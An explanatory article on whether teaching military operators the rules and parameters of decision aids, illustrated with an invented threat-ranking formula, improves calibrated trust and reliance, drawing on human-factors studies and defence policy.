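# Teaching military operators the rules behind automated advice: effects on trust and reliance

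## What trust, reliance and a decision rule mean in a cockpit

Military aircraft, ships and air-defence units use computer systems that classify radar contacts, rank threats and recommend actions. Such a system is a decision aid if it leaves the decision to a person. People who work with decision aids sometimes follow advice they should have rejected, or reject advice they should have followed. One proposed remedy is to teach operators the rules that produce the advice, including the numbers used in those rules.

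A fighter pilot's display labels an approaching aircraft hostile and recommends a missile shot, and the pilot has a few seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar shift in flying generally, with pilots controlling fewer processes themselves and spending more time evaluating computed solutions, which they then stop or allow to continue. Knowing that the aid is good overall helps the fighter pilot only a little, because the pilot needs to know whether this particular label is likely to be right. That depends on what the aid measured, how it used the measurements, and whether the situation resembles those its designers planned for.

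The simplest aids use a rule, an explicit instruction that turns inputs into a recommendation. An invented example is a rule that labels a contact hostile if it closes at more than 500 knots and sends no identification reply within 10 seconds. The 500 knots and the 10 seconds are parameters, the numbers or settings in the rule. In an aid that adds several signs up into a score, the weight given to each sign is also a parameter. A pilot who knows this rule knows that a friendly jet with a dead transponder, the radio that sends the reply, will be labelled hostile if it closes at more than 500 knots. The pilot also knows that the rule doesn't use altitude, so checking the altitude provides evidence that the aid has not already used. A pilot who knows the parameters can also tell that a contact at 510 knots only just met the speed condition. An aid built on a learned model, whose behaviour comes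 from training on data, contains no such rule for an instructor to teach.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and between people and machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, which with a decision aid means accepting or rejecting the advice. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the intention, and lack of time can stop the operator from carrying it out.

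Trust and reliance do not always occur together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes the reverse case, in which a driver claims to trust the navigation system but stays on the usual road. It attributes some of the confusion in the literature to researchers using "trust" differently, some for the attitude and others for the willingness to act on it. In its model, a person weighs how trustworthy the aid seems against the risk of doing without it. A driver can therefore judge the navigation system accurately and still follow it when they shouldn't, because they underestimate their own sense of direction.

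The same could happen to a pilot who has learned exactly how good an aid is and who doubts their own reading of the radar. So higher trust scores on a questionnaire after a course are not enough to show that anyone decides better.

Parasuraman and Riley named the two kinds of mistake misuse and disuse in their 1997 review of how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which with a decision aid means accepting advice that the operator should have rejected, as when Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Disuse is neglect or under-use of the automation. Here it means under-reliance, or rejecting advice that the operator should have accepted. Both are common enough that *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, took them as its starting point. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse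 for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people who remain in charge of it.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm threshold did not account for how rare the dangerous condition was. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, and that a rule catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones. That adds about 50 false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six are false. A crew that sees this for a month will stop paying attention, even though the rule has never missed a hostile aircraft. Knowing the threshold and the reason for it might help the crew understand the alarms, but would not reduce their number.

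Automation bias is related to over-reliance but broader. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of airline-type "glass" cockpits with electronic displays, uses the term for errors that arise when automated cues replace a vigilant search for information. Pilots make errors of commission when they follow a recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence in plain view, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Counting accepted and rejected advice misses errors of omission, because there was no advice to accept. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If that is true of all training, no course can prevent the bias, so it matters what kinds of training the underlying studies tried.

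### What trust can rest on

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for too much trust and "distrust" for too little. They add two requirements that matter in a cockpit. Trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes a lot when the aid's ability changes a lot, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to the particular function in use and to conditions at that moment. If an aid is nearly perfect over open sea and poor over a crowded airway, a pilot who trusts it "about 80%" everywhere is right on average but trusts it too little over the sea and too much over the airway.

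Lee and See, building on earlier work by Lee and Moray, sort the information that would let a pilot do better into three kinds. Performance is what the aid does and how well, including its record, reliability and predictability. Process is how the aid works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the aid and whether the present use is one they intended. For the invented rule above, performance might be the share of "hostile" labels that turned out to be correct on past missions. Process is the rule itself, including its figures of 500 knots and 10 seconds. Purpose might be the defence of a fleet in open water, which would be worth knowing before using the aid near an airport.

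These kinds of trust are distinct. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust on separate scales. The performance rating followed changes in the level of performance most closely, while the presence or absence of a fault had its largest effect on the process rating. Trust can also form before people have used the automation. In a study by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started out with high purpose-based trust.

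Training on rules and parameters supplies process information. It is a global explanation, which describes how the aid decides in general, whereas a local explanation describes why it gave one particular recommendation. The training is meant to help the operator build a mental model, a picture of how the aid works that is good enough to predict what it will do. Lee and See note that people infer one kind of information from another, and that someone who understands the process can estimate the performance. This is the main reason to teach rules, because a pilot may meet a situation for which no record of the aid's performance exists. It also means that good training should lower trust in some situations and raise it in others, so an average trust score might not change.

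Lee and See advise training operators on an aid's expected reliability and intended use as well as on the mechanisms behind its behaviour. They warn that access to this information does not by itself produce appropriate trust. Operators also judge by analogy and feeling, and under pressure they may have no attention left for analysis.

### Why the acceptance rate does not measure calibration

Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often people accept advice is not enough to measure this. In an invented example, an aid gives 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options (hostile or friendly, say), and 80 of them are right. A pilot who rejects a wrong recommendation therefore ends up with the right answer.

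Pilot A accepts all 100 recommendations and is right 80 times. Pilot B accepts 76 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones, which makes 88 right decisions. Pilot C has heard that the aid makes mistakes and rejects 30 recommendations regardless of quality. On average, Pilot C rejects 24 good recommendations and 6 bad ones and accepts the other 56 good ones, which makes 62 right decisions.

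| | Accepted | Right decisions | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 100 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Pilot B | 84 | 88 | 95% | 60% |
| Pilot C | 70 | 62 | 70% | 30% |

Pilot C did worst because C was sceptical of the aid. Each time C blindly rejects a recommendation, the chance of being right falls from 80% to 20%, so thirty rejections mean 18 fewer right decisions. A course that only makes pilots warier of an aid that is usually right will therefore do harm.

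The acceptance rate does not show whether a pilot rejected the right recommendations. Another pilot might also reject 30 but catch all 20 bad ones among them, and would then be right 90 times. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation between acceptance rate and accuracy. In their example, an aid is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations. The person's accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 they accept. Applied to the cockpit aid, their formula gives a range of 60 to 100 right decisions for a pilot who accepts 80 recommendations. A pilot who accepts fewer than 60 of the 100 cannot do as well as Pilot A, even if they reject all 20 bad ones.

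For this reason, studies of appropriate reliance often report two rates, shown in the last two columns of the table. Correct acceptance is the share of good recommendations the person accepts, and correct rejection is the share of bad ones the person rejects. The rates have to be read together, since Pilot A scores 100% on one and zero on the other. For a pilot who cannot tell good advice from bad, they add up to 100% on average, as they do for both A and C. Training should raise the total above 100%, as with Pilot B, whose rates add up to 155%.

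Even these rates overstate how well people use good advice because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, someone may accept it only because they had already reached the same answer. They propose having people decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise, and counting only the cases where the advice differs from the first answer. Suppose Pilot B would have been right unaided on 64 of the 80 good recommendations. That leaves 16 where the aid could correct a mistake, and B accepted the correction in 12 of them, or 75%, well below the original 95%. Suppose too that B would have been right unaided on 15 of the 20 bad recommendations. B kept the right answer on 12 of those, or 80%. Of the 8 bad recommendations B followed, only 3 caused a mistake, since B would have made the same mistake without the aid in the other 5.

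Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Among those who received plain advice, people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice only about 30% of the time, which is a good deal of under-reliance. People who were right at first resisted wrong advice about 72% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues object to comparing answers before and after advice, because many real decisions have no separate first stage and people may anchor on their first answer. A pilot with four seconds to decide will not record a first opinion, so this measure is mainly useful in the simulator.

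Schemmer and colleagues say that how high the two rates should be depends on the task, although for their own purposes they call reliance appropriate when person and aid together outperform either alone. Pilot B passes that test, with 88 right decisions against 80 for the aid and 79 for B unaided. But the test counts all errors equally, and firing on a friendly aircraft is a different kind of error from letting a hostile one come closer. For some advice, nobody can say what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust suits well-defined problems and misleads where goals and options are unclear. Whether an aircraft is hostile is a well-defined question, even if the answer arrives late, but whether to press an attack or turn back often isn't, and the two rates are of little use there.

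### Four views of the remedy

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes harmful incidents partly to users who misunderstand what a system can do. It also concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Proposed remedies differ in which of these problems they address and when. Some would teach operators the rules and their parameters, so that they can work out where the advice will go wrong. Others would teach how often and in what conditions the aid fails, whatever the reason. A third group would have the aid display its reasons with each recommendation, while the pilot is deciding. A fourth would change the organisation and the design of the aid, because its supporters doubt that training individual operators can make up for faults in either.

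## The case for teaching operators the rules and their parameters

The main argument for teaching operators the rules is that it prepares them for situations in which the aid has no track record, which an enemy has good reason to create. A pilot has only seconds to read reasons on a display, but can learn the rules on the ground, with time to think, and then use them to predict what the aid will do with contacts that no pilot has met before.

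### A threat-ranking aid, worked through

Suppose that an aid scores every radar contact from 0 to 1 and flags the contact as a threat if the score is 0.6 or more. It calculates the score like this:

Score = 0.4 × range + 0.3 × closing speed + 0.2 × heading + 0.1 × identification

Each term also runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a greater threat. In this invented aid, the range term is 1 for a contact within 10 miles and falls steadily to 0 at 60 miles. The closing-speed term is 0 if the gap is not shrinking and rises to 1 at 1,000 knots. The heading term is 1 if the contact points straight at the fighter and falls to 0 if it points 90 degrees or more away. The identification term is 0 for a contact that answers as civil or friendly and 1 for a contact that does not answer.

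Now an airliner appears 15 miles away, closing at 800 knots. It identifies itself as civil, and its heading is 9 degrees to one side of the fighter. Its terms are 0.9 for range, 0.8 for closing speed, 0.9 for heading and 0 for identification, so its score is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.78, and the aid flags it.

A pilot who knows only that the aid ranks threats may take the flag as evidence that the aircraft is hostile. One who has been taught the rules can see from the weights that identification changes the score by at most 0.1. The airliner would have scored 0.88 without its civil reply, so the aid would have flagged it either way, and the flag is almost no evidence of who the aircraft is. It shows only that something is near and approaching fast. That is a reason to suspect an enemy only where enemies fly like this more often than other aircraft do, which may be true over empty sea but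 not beside an airway.

A pilot who knows the weights can also tell what to check next. Range and speed produced most of the score, so a pilot who sees the flag and then feels more certain because the contact is close and fast has counted the same evidence twice. More useful checks are the civil reply, which the aid barely used, and altitude and filed flight plans, which it did not use at all.

One easily missed consequence of the rule is that the fighter's own speed affects the score, because closing speed depends on both aircraft. An airliner at 450 knots and a fighter at 350 close at about 800 knots if they fly towards each other. If the fighter accelerates to 550, the closing speed rises to about 1,000 knots and the airliner's score goes from 0.78 to 0.84, although the airliner has done nothing different.

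Suppose a squadron has used the aid only over open sea and moves to a base beside a busy airway. An airliner flying straight at the fighter with a closing speed of 800 knots gets 0.24 for speed, 0.2 for heading and nothing for identification. To be flagged, it needs another 0.16 from range, which it reaches at 40 miles. The pilot can therefore predict, before the first flight from the new base, that the aid will flag every such airliner within 40 miles.

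The same arithmetic shows which enemies the aid will miss. A contact that is not closing and is not pointed at the fighter cannot score more than 0.5, because range and identification together add at most 0.5. A hostile jet that crosses ahead of the fighter at 10 miles, closing at 100 knots and not answering identification queries, scores 0.53, which is too low to be flagged. A pilot who assumes an unflagged contact is safe would commit the error of omission that Mosier and colleagues describe.

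| Contact | Range | Closing speed | Heading | Identification | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner approaching, answers as civil | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Hostile jet crossing ahead, no answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | No |
| Friendly jet, answers as friendly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | No |
| Same friendly jet, transponder dead | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | Yes |

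The identification reply determines whether an aircraft is flagged only if the other three terms add up to at least 0.5 but less than 0.6, as they do for the friendly jet.

Pilots do these sums in the classroom, not at low level with a missile warning sounding. They take a few conclusions into the cockpit: the reply hardly counts, a crossing contact may never get a flag, and speeding up makes everything ahead look more threatening.

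### Faults that operators can foresee

Some older laboratory work supports the idea that a fault damages trust less when operators understand it. Muir and Moray found that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault that was always the same size. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, a permanent fault reduced trust until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. Riley found in 1994 that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

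These findings matter particularly for under-reliance, because an operator who can explain a failure has less reason to write off the whole aid. For example, the airliner's false alarm gives a pilot who knows the weights no reason to doubt the aid's ranking of two silent jets over open sea. But the people in these studies knew about the fault and did not necessarily know the rule. An instructor might get the same benefit by telling operators that a pump runs slow, without explaining how its controller works. Experiments that show people the rule itself are a more direct test. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor found that showing the rule affected the trust people reported.

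Military aircrew have themselves asked for predictability. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) collects the proceedings of a workshop in Cambridge where pilots, cockpit designers and software specialists discussed an "electronic crewmember", an intelligent aid that would share the work of flying a mission. The aircrew would accept one if it did not surprise them and they always stayed in charge. They also wanted aids to offer information relevant to their own decision criteria, and they did not want to become button-pushers.

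Teaching the rule serves both wishes. Pilots who can predict the aid are surprised less often, and pilots who know its criteria can compare them with their own. For example, a pilot who would never fire on a contact with a valid civil reply can see at once that the threat-ranking aid weighs that reply very differently. However, the workshop recorded the opinions of invited experts and didn't measure whether pilots who know the rules make better decisions.

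### Trust as a judgement about one situation

Cohen, Parasuraman, Serfaty and Andes built a training strategy around a similar idea in a 1997 report, *Trust in decision aids: A model and a training strategy*. In their model, trust is a pilot's judgement of how likely the aid is to do well in a particular situation, given what the pilot can observe at the time. That judgement should change with the situation, even if the aid stays the same.

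In a 1998 version, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman set out this judgement as an argument, using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. An argument in this scheme has a claim, grounds for the claim, a warrant that connects the two, and rebuttals, which are conditions under which the claim would fail. For the threat-ranking aid, the claim might be that a flagged contact is hostile. The grounds are that the fighter is over open sea and its radar is working. The warrant is that in such places, aircraft that approach fast and close are usually hostile. A nearby airway is a rebuttal. The more likely it is that a rebuttal applies, the less strongly the pilot should believe the claim.

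Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is inappropriate trust, which arises when users do not understand the conditions that make an aid perform well or badly. Trainers should therefore teach pilots to recognise these conditions and look for them before accepting a recommendation. Telling pilots to be more trusting or more sceptical would raise or lower their trust regardless of those conditions. Lee and See drew on the group's work for their requirement that trust should have resolution.

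The model does not settle how a pilot should learn about those conditions. A squadron could discover from its records that flags near airways are usually wrong, and teach that without mentioning the rule's weights. The rule adds a way to derive conditions that nobody has listed yet, such as the effect of the fighter's own speed. The model is also compatible with helping the pilot during the decision. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014), a later paper that Cohen and Parasuraman co-wrote, proposes visual cues to help operators judge how far an aid deserves trust. One of its premises is that operators find it harder to understand how algorithms reach their decisions as the algorithms become more advanced. That counts against relying on classroom teaching alone as aids become more complicated.

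### Pilots and faulty aids

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, applied the laboratory research to a fighter cockpit. Their report for the US Air Force describes a ground-attack mission in a single-seat aircraft. The pilot crosses the front line at 50 to 500 feet, probably at night and in poor weather, and depends on visible-light, infrared and radar systems, none of which gives enough information alone.

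Raeth and Reising describe three sources of faults in pilots' decision aids. Most aids use heuristics, rules of thumb designed to produce acceptable advice but not guaranteed to produce the best, so they sometimes give false alarms or poor routes even when everything works as designed. Hardware can also fail, as when a circuit breaker trips and disables a sensor or processor. Finally, errors in software, databases, data links or specifications can cause an aid to give bad advice even when its hardware is sound.

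Knowing the rule helps with each of these, but not equally. The flag on the airliner is a false alarm from the heuristic, and a pilot who knows the weights can predict it. For a hardware failure, the pilot needs to know which inputs the rule uses and what the aid does when one is missing. A coding error is harder because the aid no longer follows the rule the pilot learned, so predictions from the rule will be wrong. But a pilot who expects no flag and sees one has a reason to suspect the aid, which a pilot who never learned the rule would not have.

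Raeth and Reising then modelled how trust would change during such a mission. They started from Lee and Moray's equations, in which trust depends on recent trust, the automation's performance and its faults. They added a term for danger, let the size of a fault vary continuously from 0 to 100%, and gave the pilot a longer memory of earlier events, weighted differently for different types of pilot.

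In Lee and Moray's data, going back more than one step did not improve the fit. Raeth and Reising added the longer memory because they thought combat and different kinds of pilot required it, so the model's predictions about experienced and inexperienced pilots are only hypotheses. The model also doesn't distinguish a pilot who understands a fault from one who doesn't, which is a serious omission if the case for teaching rules is right. In that case, two pilots with the same experience, in the same danger, should react differently to the flag on the airliner when only one of them knows the weights. A simulator study could test this.

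### A training sequence

A course on the threat-ranking aid could proceed in six steps.

1. The instructor explains the inputs and their sources. Range and closing speed come from the fighter's radar, for example, while heading might come from another aircraft over a data link and identification from a transponder reply. Trainees learn how each source can go wrong and how old its data may be.

2. The instructor gives the weights, the threshold and the designers' reasons for choosing them. Trainees calculate the most that each input can add to the score, and discover for themselves that a civil reply is worth no more than 0.1.

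3. Trainees list what the rule ignores, such as altitude, flight plans, radio calls and whether the contact is turning. They then work out which of these they could check from the cockpit.

4. Trainees predict the aid's output for contacts close to the threshold, and commit to an answer before the instructor reveals the real one. Pairs that differ in a single term are useful here. The friendly jet with a working transponder scores 0.58, and the same jet with a dead one scores 0.68.

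5. The instructor introduces faulty inputs. Suppose that a silent, hostile contact scores 0.8 for range, 0.7 for closing speed, 0.8 for heading and 1 for identification, a total of 0.79. Jamming then removes the closing speed, and the aid treats the missing value as 0. The score drops to 0.58 and the flag disappears, though the contact is as dangerous as before. How the aid fills in missing data is a parameter too, and a list of weights does not reveal it.

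6. The final test uses contacts that the trainees have not seen. For each one they predict whether the aid will flag it, decide whether to accept the result, and name the first check they would make. A trainee can recite all four weights and still believe that the flag on the airliner shows hostile intent, so a test of recall would pass people who cannot use what they have learned.

The test should include both good and bad recommendations, so that the instructor can calculate correct acceptance as well as correct rejection.

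This sequence was constructed for the invented aid, and the support for its parts varies. Lee and See advise training operators on the mechanisms behind an aid's behaviour, which supports teaching the inputs, the weights and the threshold. Cohen and colleagues emphasise the conditions for good and bad performance, which supports the work on ignored evidence and faulty inputs. Raeth and Reising supply kinds of fault to practise on. The exercises near the threshold and the test of prediction are inferences. If the main benefit of knowing a rule is being able to predict the aid, trainees should practise predicting it, and instructors should test whether they can.

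### What official rules require operators to understand

Official rules already require military operators to understand their systems, but do not specify how much they must understand. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that select targets without further human input and semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person selects the targets and the system may help by cueing or prioritising them. It would plausibly cover a threat-ranking aid that forms part of a fighter's weapon system.

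The directive's January 2023 version requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status. It also makes the military departments responsible for training and doctrine that give operators and commanders an understanding of the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy. That understanding must hold in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. "Functioning" is the closest the directive comes to requiring knowledge of the rules, and a course could probably meet that requirement with a general description. The directive does not require operators to be able to state a threshold or predict an output.

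The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* makes understanding one of its five principles for AI. It requires the relevant people to understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs to a degree appropriate to their role. This may include knowing the system's purpose, the environments it suits, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it can fail. In Lee and See's terms, most of this is information about purpose and performance, and a crew could know all of it without learning how the system calculates a score. The ministry's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, followed in November 2024 with directions for putting the principles into practice.

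Under NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI, applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but the principles do not specify what an individual operator should know. Both the British and the NATO texts are about AI, so a fixed formula with four terms might fall outside them. The American directive applies according to what the weapon does, regardless of the technique its designers used.

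CSET's 2024 report on automation bias recommends that organisations create and maintain qualification standards for user understanding. This goes further than requiring training, since a person can attend a course and still fail to qualify. However, the report's main example of user misunderstanding is Tesla drivers, who need no special course before switching on driver assistance. Fighter pilots already train for years and requalify often, so a new standard might achieve less for them. CSET also does not specify what a qualified user should be able to do. For an aid with explicit rules, a reasonable standard would be that users can predict its output on unfamiliar cases.

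### Rule sets that are too large or too secret

The invented aid has four weights and one threshold, but a real aid may have hundreds of rules, many with exceptions. No squadron has time to teach them all, and pilots would not remember them. Supporters can reply that pilots need only the rules that would change a decision. An engineer can calculate how much each input can change a score, and an instructor can then teach the few results that matter, such as the 0.1 for identification.

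Teaching a partial account of the rules works well for aids that add up a score, because each input has a fixed maximum effect. It works less well for long chains of if-then rules, in which one exception can reverse the result. Suppose the designers add a rule that flags every contact within 5 miles regardless of its score. A pilot who has learned only the scoring formula will confidently but wrongly predict that the aid won't flag a slow friendly aircraft 3 miles away. A partial account can therefore do harm unless the instructor also explains which cases it doesn't cover. If nobody can identify those cases, the pilot is better off learning from records of the aid's failures.

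Software updates add to the problem. If the designers lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, the aid will flag the airliner on its head-on approach from about 52 miles instead of 40. It will also flag the crossing jet at 0.53, and a pilot who remembers the old threshold may dismiss that flag as a malfunction. An air force that teaches parameters therefore has to teach them again whenever they change. The mission that Raeth and Reising describe begins about three hours before take-off with briefing and planning, when pilots form many of the preconceptions that later affect their decisions. That would be a natural time to explain a new threshold. In some systems, such as the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, the crew or its commander chooses settings before the action starts, so they have to know what those settings do.

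Secrecy is a harder problem. An enemy who obtained the formula would know that a crossing course and a low closing speed keep the score below the threshold. Pilots already work with classified tactics, so this risk doesn't rule out teaching them the formula. But an air force may be unwilling to share the figures with allied crews, and a manufacturer may consider them proprietary. Instructors could then rank the factors by importance without giving the numbers. Pilots would still learn that a civil reply hardly affects the score, which is the main lesson of the airliner case, but they couldn't predict results near the threshold, such as the distance at which airliners start to set off flags.

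A simulator could restore some of that ability by letting trainees try out contacts and see which ones the aid flags. But a trainee could work out the relative weights by changing one term at a time and noting when the flag appears, so the air force would have to guard the simulator as closely as the formula.

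## The case for teaching how often and where an aid fails

An air force can avoid some of these problems by teaching pilots what the aid gets wrong rather than how it works. A course has no room for a thousand rules, but the aid's record near busy airways fits on one line. The record also includes failures that the rules would not predict, such as those caused by a coding error. On this view, pilots mainly need to know how often the aid is right in each kind of situation, which they can learn from figures, practice and seeing the aid fail. Secrecy is still a problem, because an enemy would find a list of the situations in which an aid fails at least as useful as its formula.

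### When knowing the rule is not enough

Some infantry identification devices follow a rule that is easy to learn. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Bryant (2009), summarising a Canadian defence research project in *Combat Identification (15au)*, explains that if no reply comes back, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

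A soldier who knows only the rule can't tell how likely a silent target is to be an enemy. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If the transponder works for 80% of friends, 10 friends and all 50 enemies stay silent, so a silent target is an enemy 83% of the time. If it works for only half of friends, 25 friends stay silent and the figure drops to 67%. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, a soldier with no other evidence should fire only when the chance of an enemy is above 80%. Silence would then justify firing only with the more reliable device, although both follow the same rule.

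Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how often an aid fails. In their experiments, as Bryant describes them, participants used a simulated identification device to decide whom to engage. The researchers worked out how readily each participant fired from how often they correctly engaged enemies and wrongly engaged friends. They then compared this with the best level for that device, given the share of enemies and the seriousness of each kind of error. Participants who fired too readily when the device gave no response were relying on it too much.

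Participants found it hard to estimate the device's reliability themselves, which counts against leaving soldiers to learn it from practice. Telling participants the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. Beliefs about reliability correlated with trust, and trust correlated with reliance, but beliefs and reliance were not highly correlated. A soldier can therefore know the true figure and still not adjust their reliance to match it.

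A follow-up experiment showed participants the aid's reliability on its display. They were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identification than when it showed them separately.

### Confidence that changes during a flight

An operator who knows only an aid's overall reliability still can't tell how reliable it is in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy with an aid that helps pilots detect and handle icing in flight. The aid used a neural network, a type of learned model. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw continually updated information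 about the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task. A later briefing by Taylor describes this as a "confidence trend display", which showed both the current level of confidence and how it had changed.

The pilots who saw updated information about the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is good evidence that experienced pilots can use information about reliability case by case, which is what Lee and See mean by resolution.

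McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is weaker evidence for a training course. Pilots got the confidence information from the aid during the flight, and a briefing on the ground could replace it only if they could recognise the conditions in which confidence should be low. The experiment also had no group that learned how the network reached its conclusions, so it doesn't show that knowing an aid's reliability is more useful than knowing how it works. The method also depends on the aid reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Under jamming, for example, the threat-ranking aid may report full confidence in a score that is far too low.

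### Seeing the aid fail

People who know that an aid can fail may still not check it when they are busy. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that operators check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this complacency. People who practice with an aid that always works may even learn to see checking as a waste of time.

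In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training in which the aid sometimes failed. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one who had not followed the procedure. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they also had two side tasks to do.

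The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. In the 100-minute test that followed, it handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in training |
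|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Training sharply reduced errors of omission the first time the aid missed something. By the second miss the groups were about equal, because the warned group had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. A fighter pilot may not survive the aid's first real failure, so the lesson is worth teaching in training. However, the groups were small, and 18% represents two people.

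Errors of commission did not fall. Most people who accepted the false diagnosis had not checked it fully, but about a fifth had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. People who had seen the aid give false diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail, so a course has to stage each kind of failure. For the threat-ranking aid, trainees would need to see both an airliner that the aid flags and a hostile jet that it does not.

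These results also qualify the review's conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. A warning alone did little to prevent omissions when the aid first missed something. Two staged failures prevented most omissions but did not reduce errors from following false advice.

### The collision avoidance system on the F-16

Fighter pilots' experience with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) suggests that they care most about one kind of failure. Auto-GCAS takes control of the aircraft, so it is not a decision aid as defined here. But leaving it on is a form of reliance, because pilots can switch it off. According to *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, ground collisions are the leading cause of F-16 losses, and the US Air Force introduced the system for routine F-16 operations in 2014.

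Auto-GCAS is meant for pilots who have lost their sense of which way is up or fainted under high acceleration. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which is useless to an unconscious pilot. Auto-GCAS detects an imminent collision with the ground, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 G and hands control back.

The hard part of designing Auto-GCAS was deciding when it should act. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that earlier efforts had used height above the ground to define an unwanted activation. Height is a poor guide because an aircraft at 1,000 feet has 10 seconds left if it descends at 100 feet per second, but only 2 if it descends at 500. The designers of Auto-GCAS used time instead. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, then rated their anxiety to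 show whether they had pulled up too late or too soon.

These tests led to what the developers call a nuisance budget. This is the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. If the two are 1.5 seconds apart in a given dive, the system has 1.5 seconds to act.

Pilots feared that the collision-avoidance system would act too early and spoil an attack. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, describe "fierce resistance" from pilots to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983. In response to the pilots' fear, the designers made it the system's first priority to do no harm, its second to stay out of the pilot's way, and its third to avoid a collision.

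Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 minutes to an hour each. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms, and next on its reliability, which they had experienced in testing. They also valued the two chevrons on the head-up display that come together as an activation approaches, and the system's use of the same pull-up they had learned to fly themselves. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who looked at the engineers' side, credit part of the system's success to the close fit between the engineers' and test pilots' cultures.

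Most of this is knowledge of performance, but some is knowledge of process. The chevrons show a pilot how close the aircraft is to the system's threshold, and a pilot who recognises the manoeuvre also knows something about how the system works.

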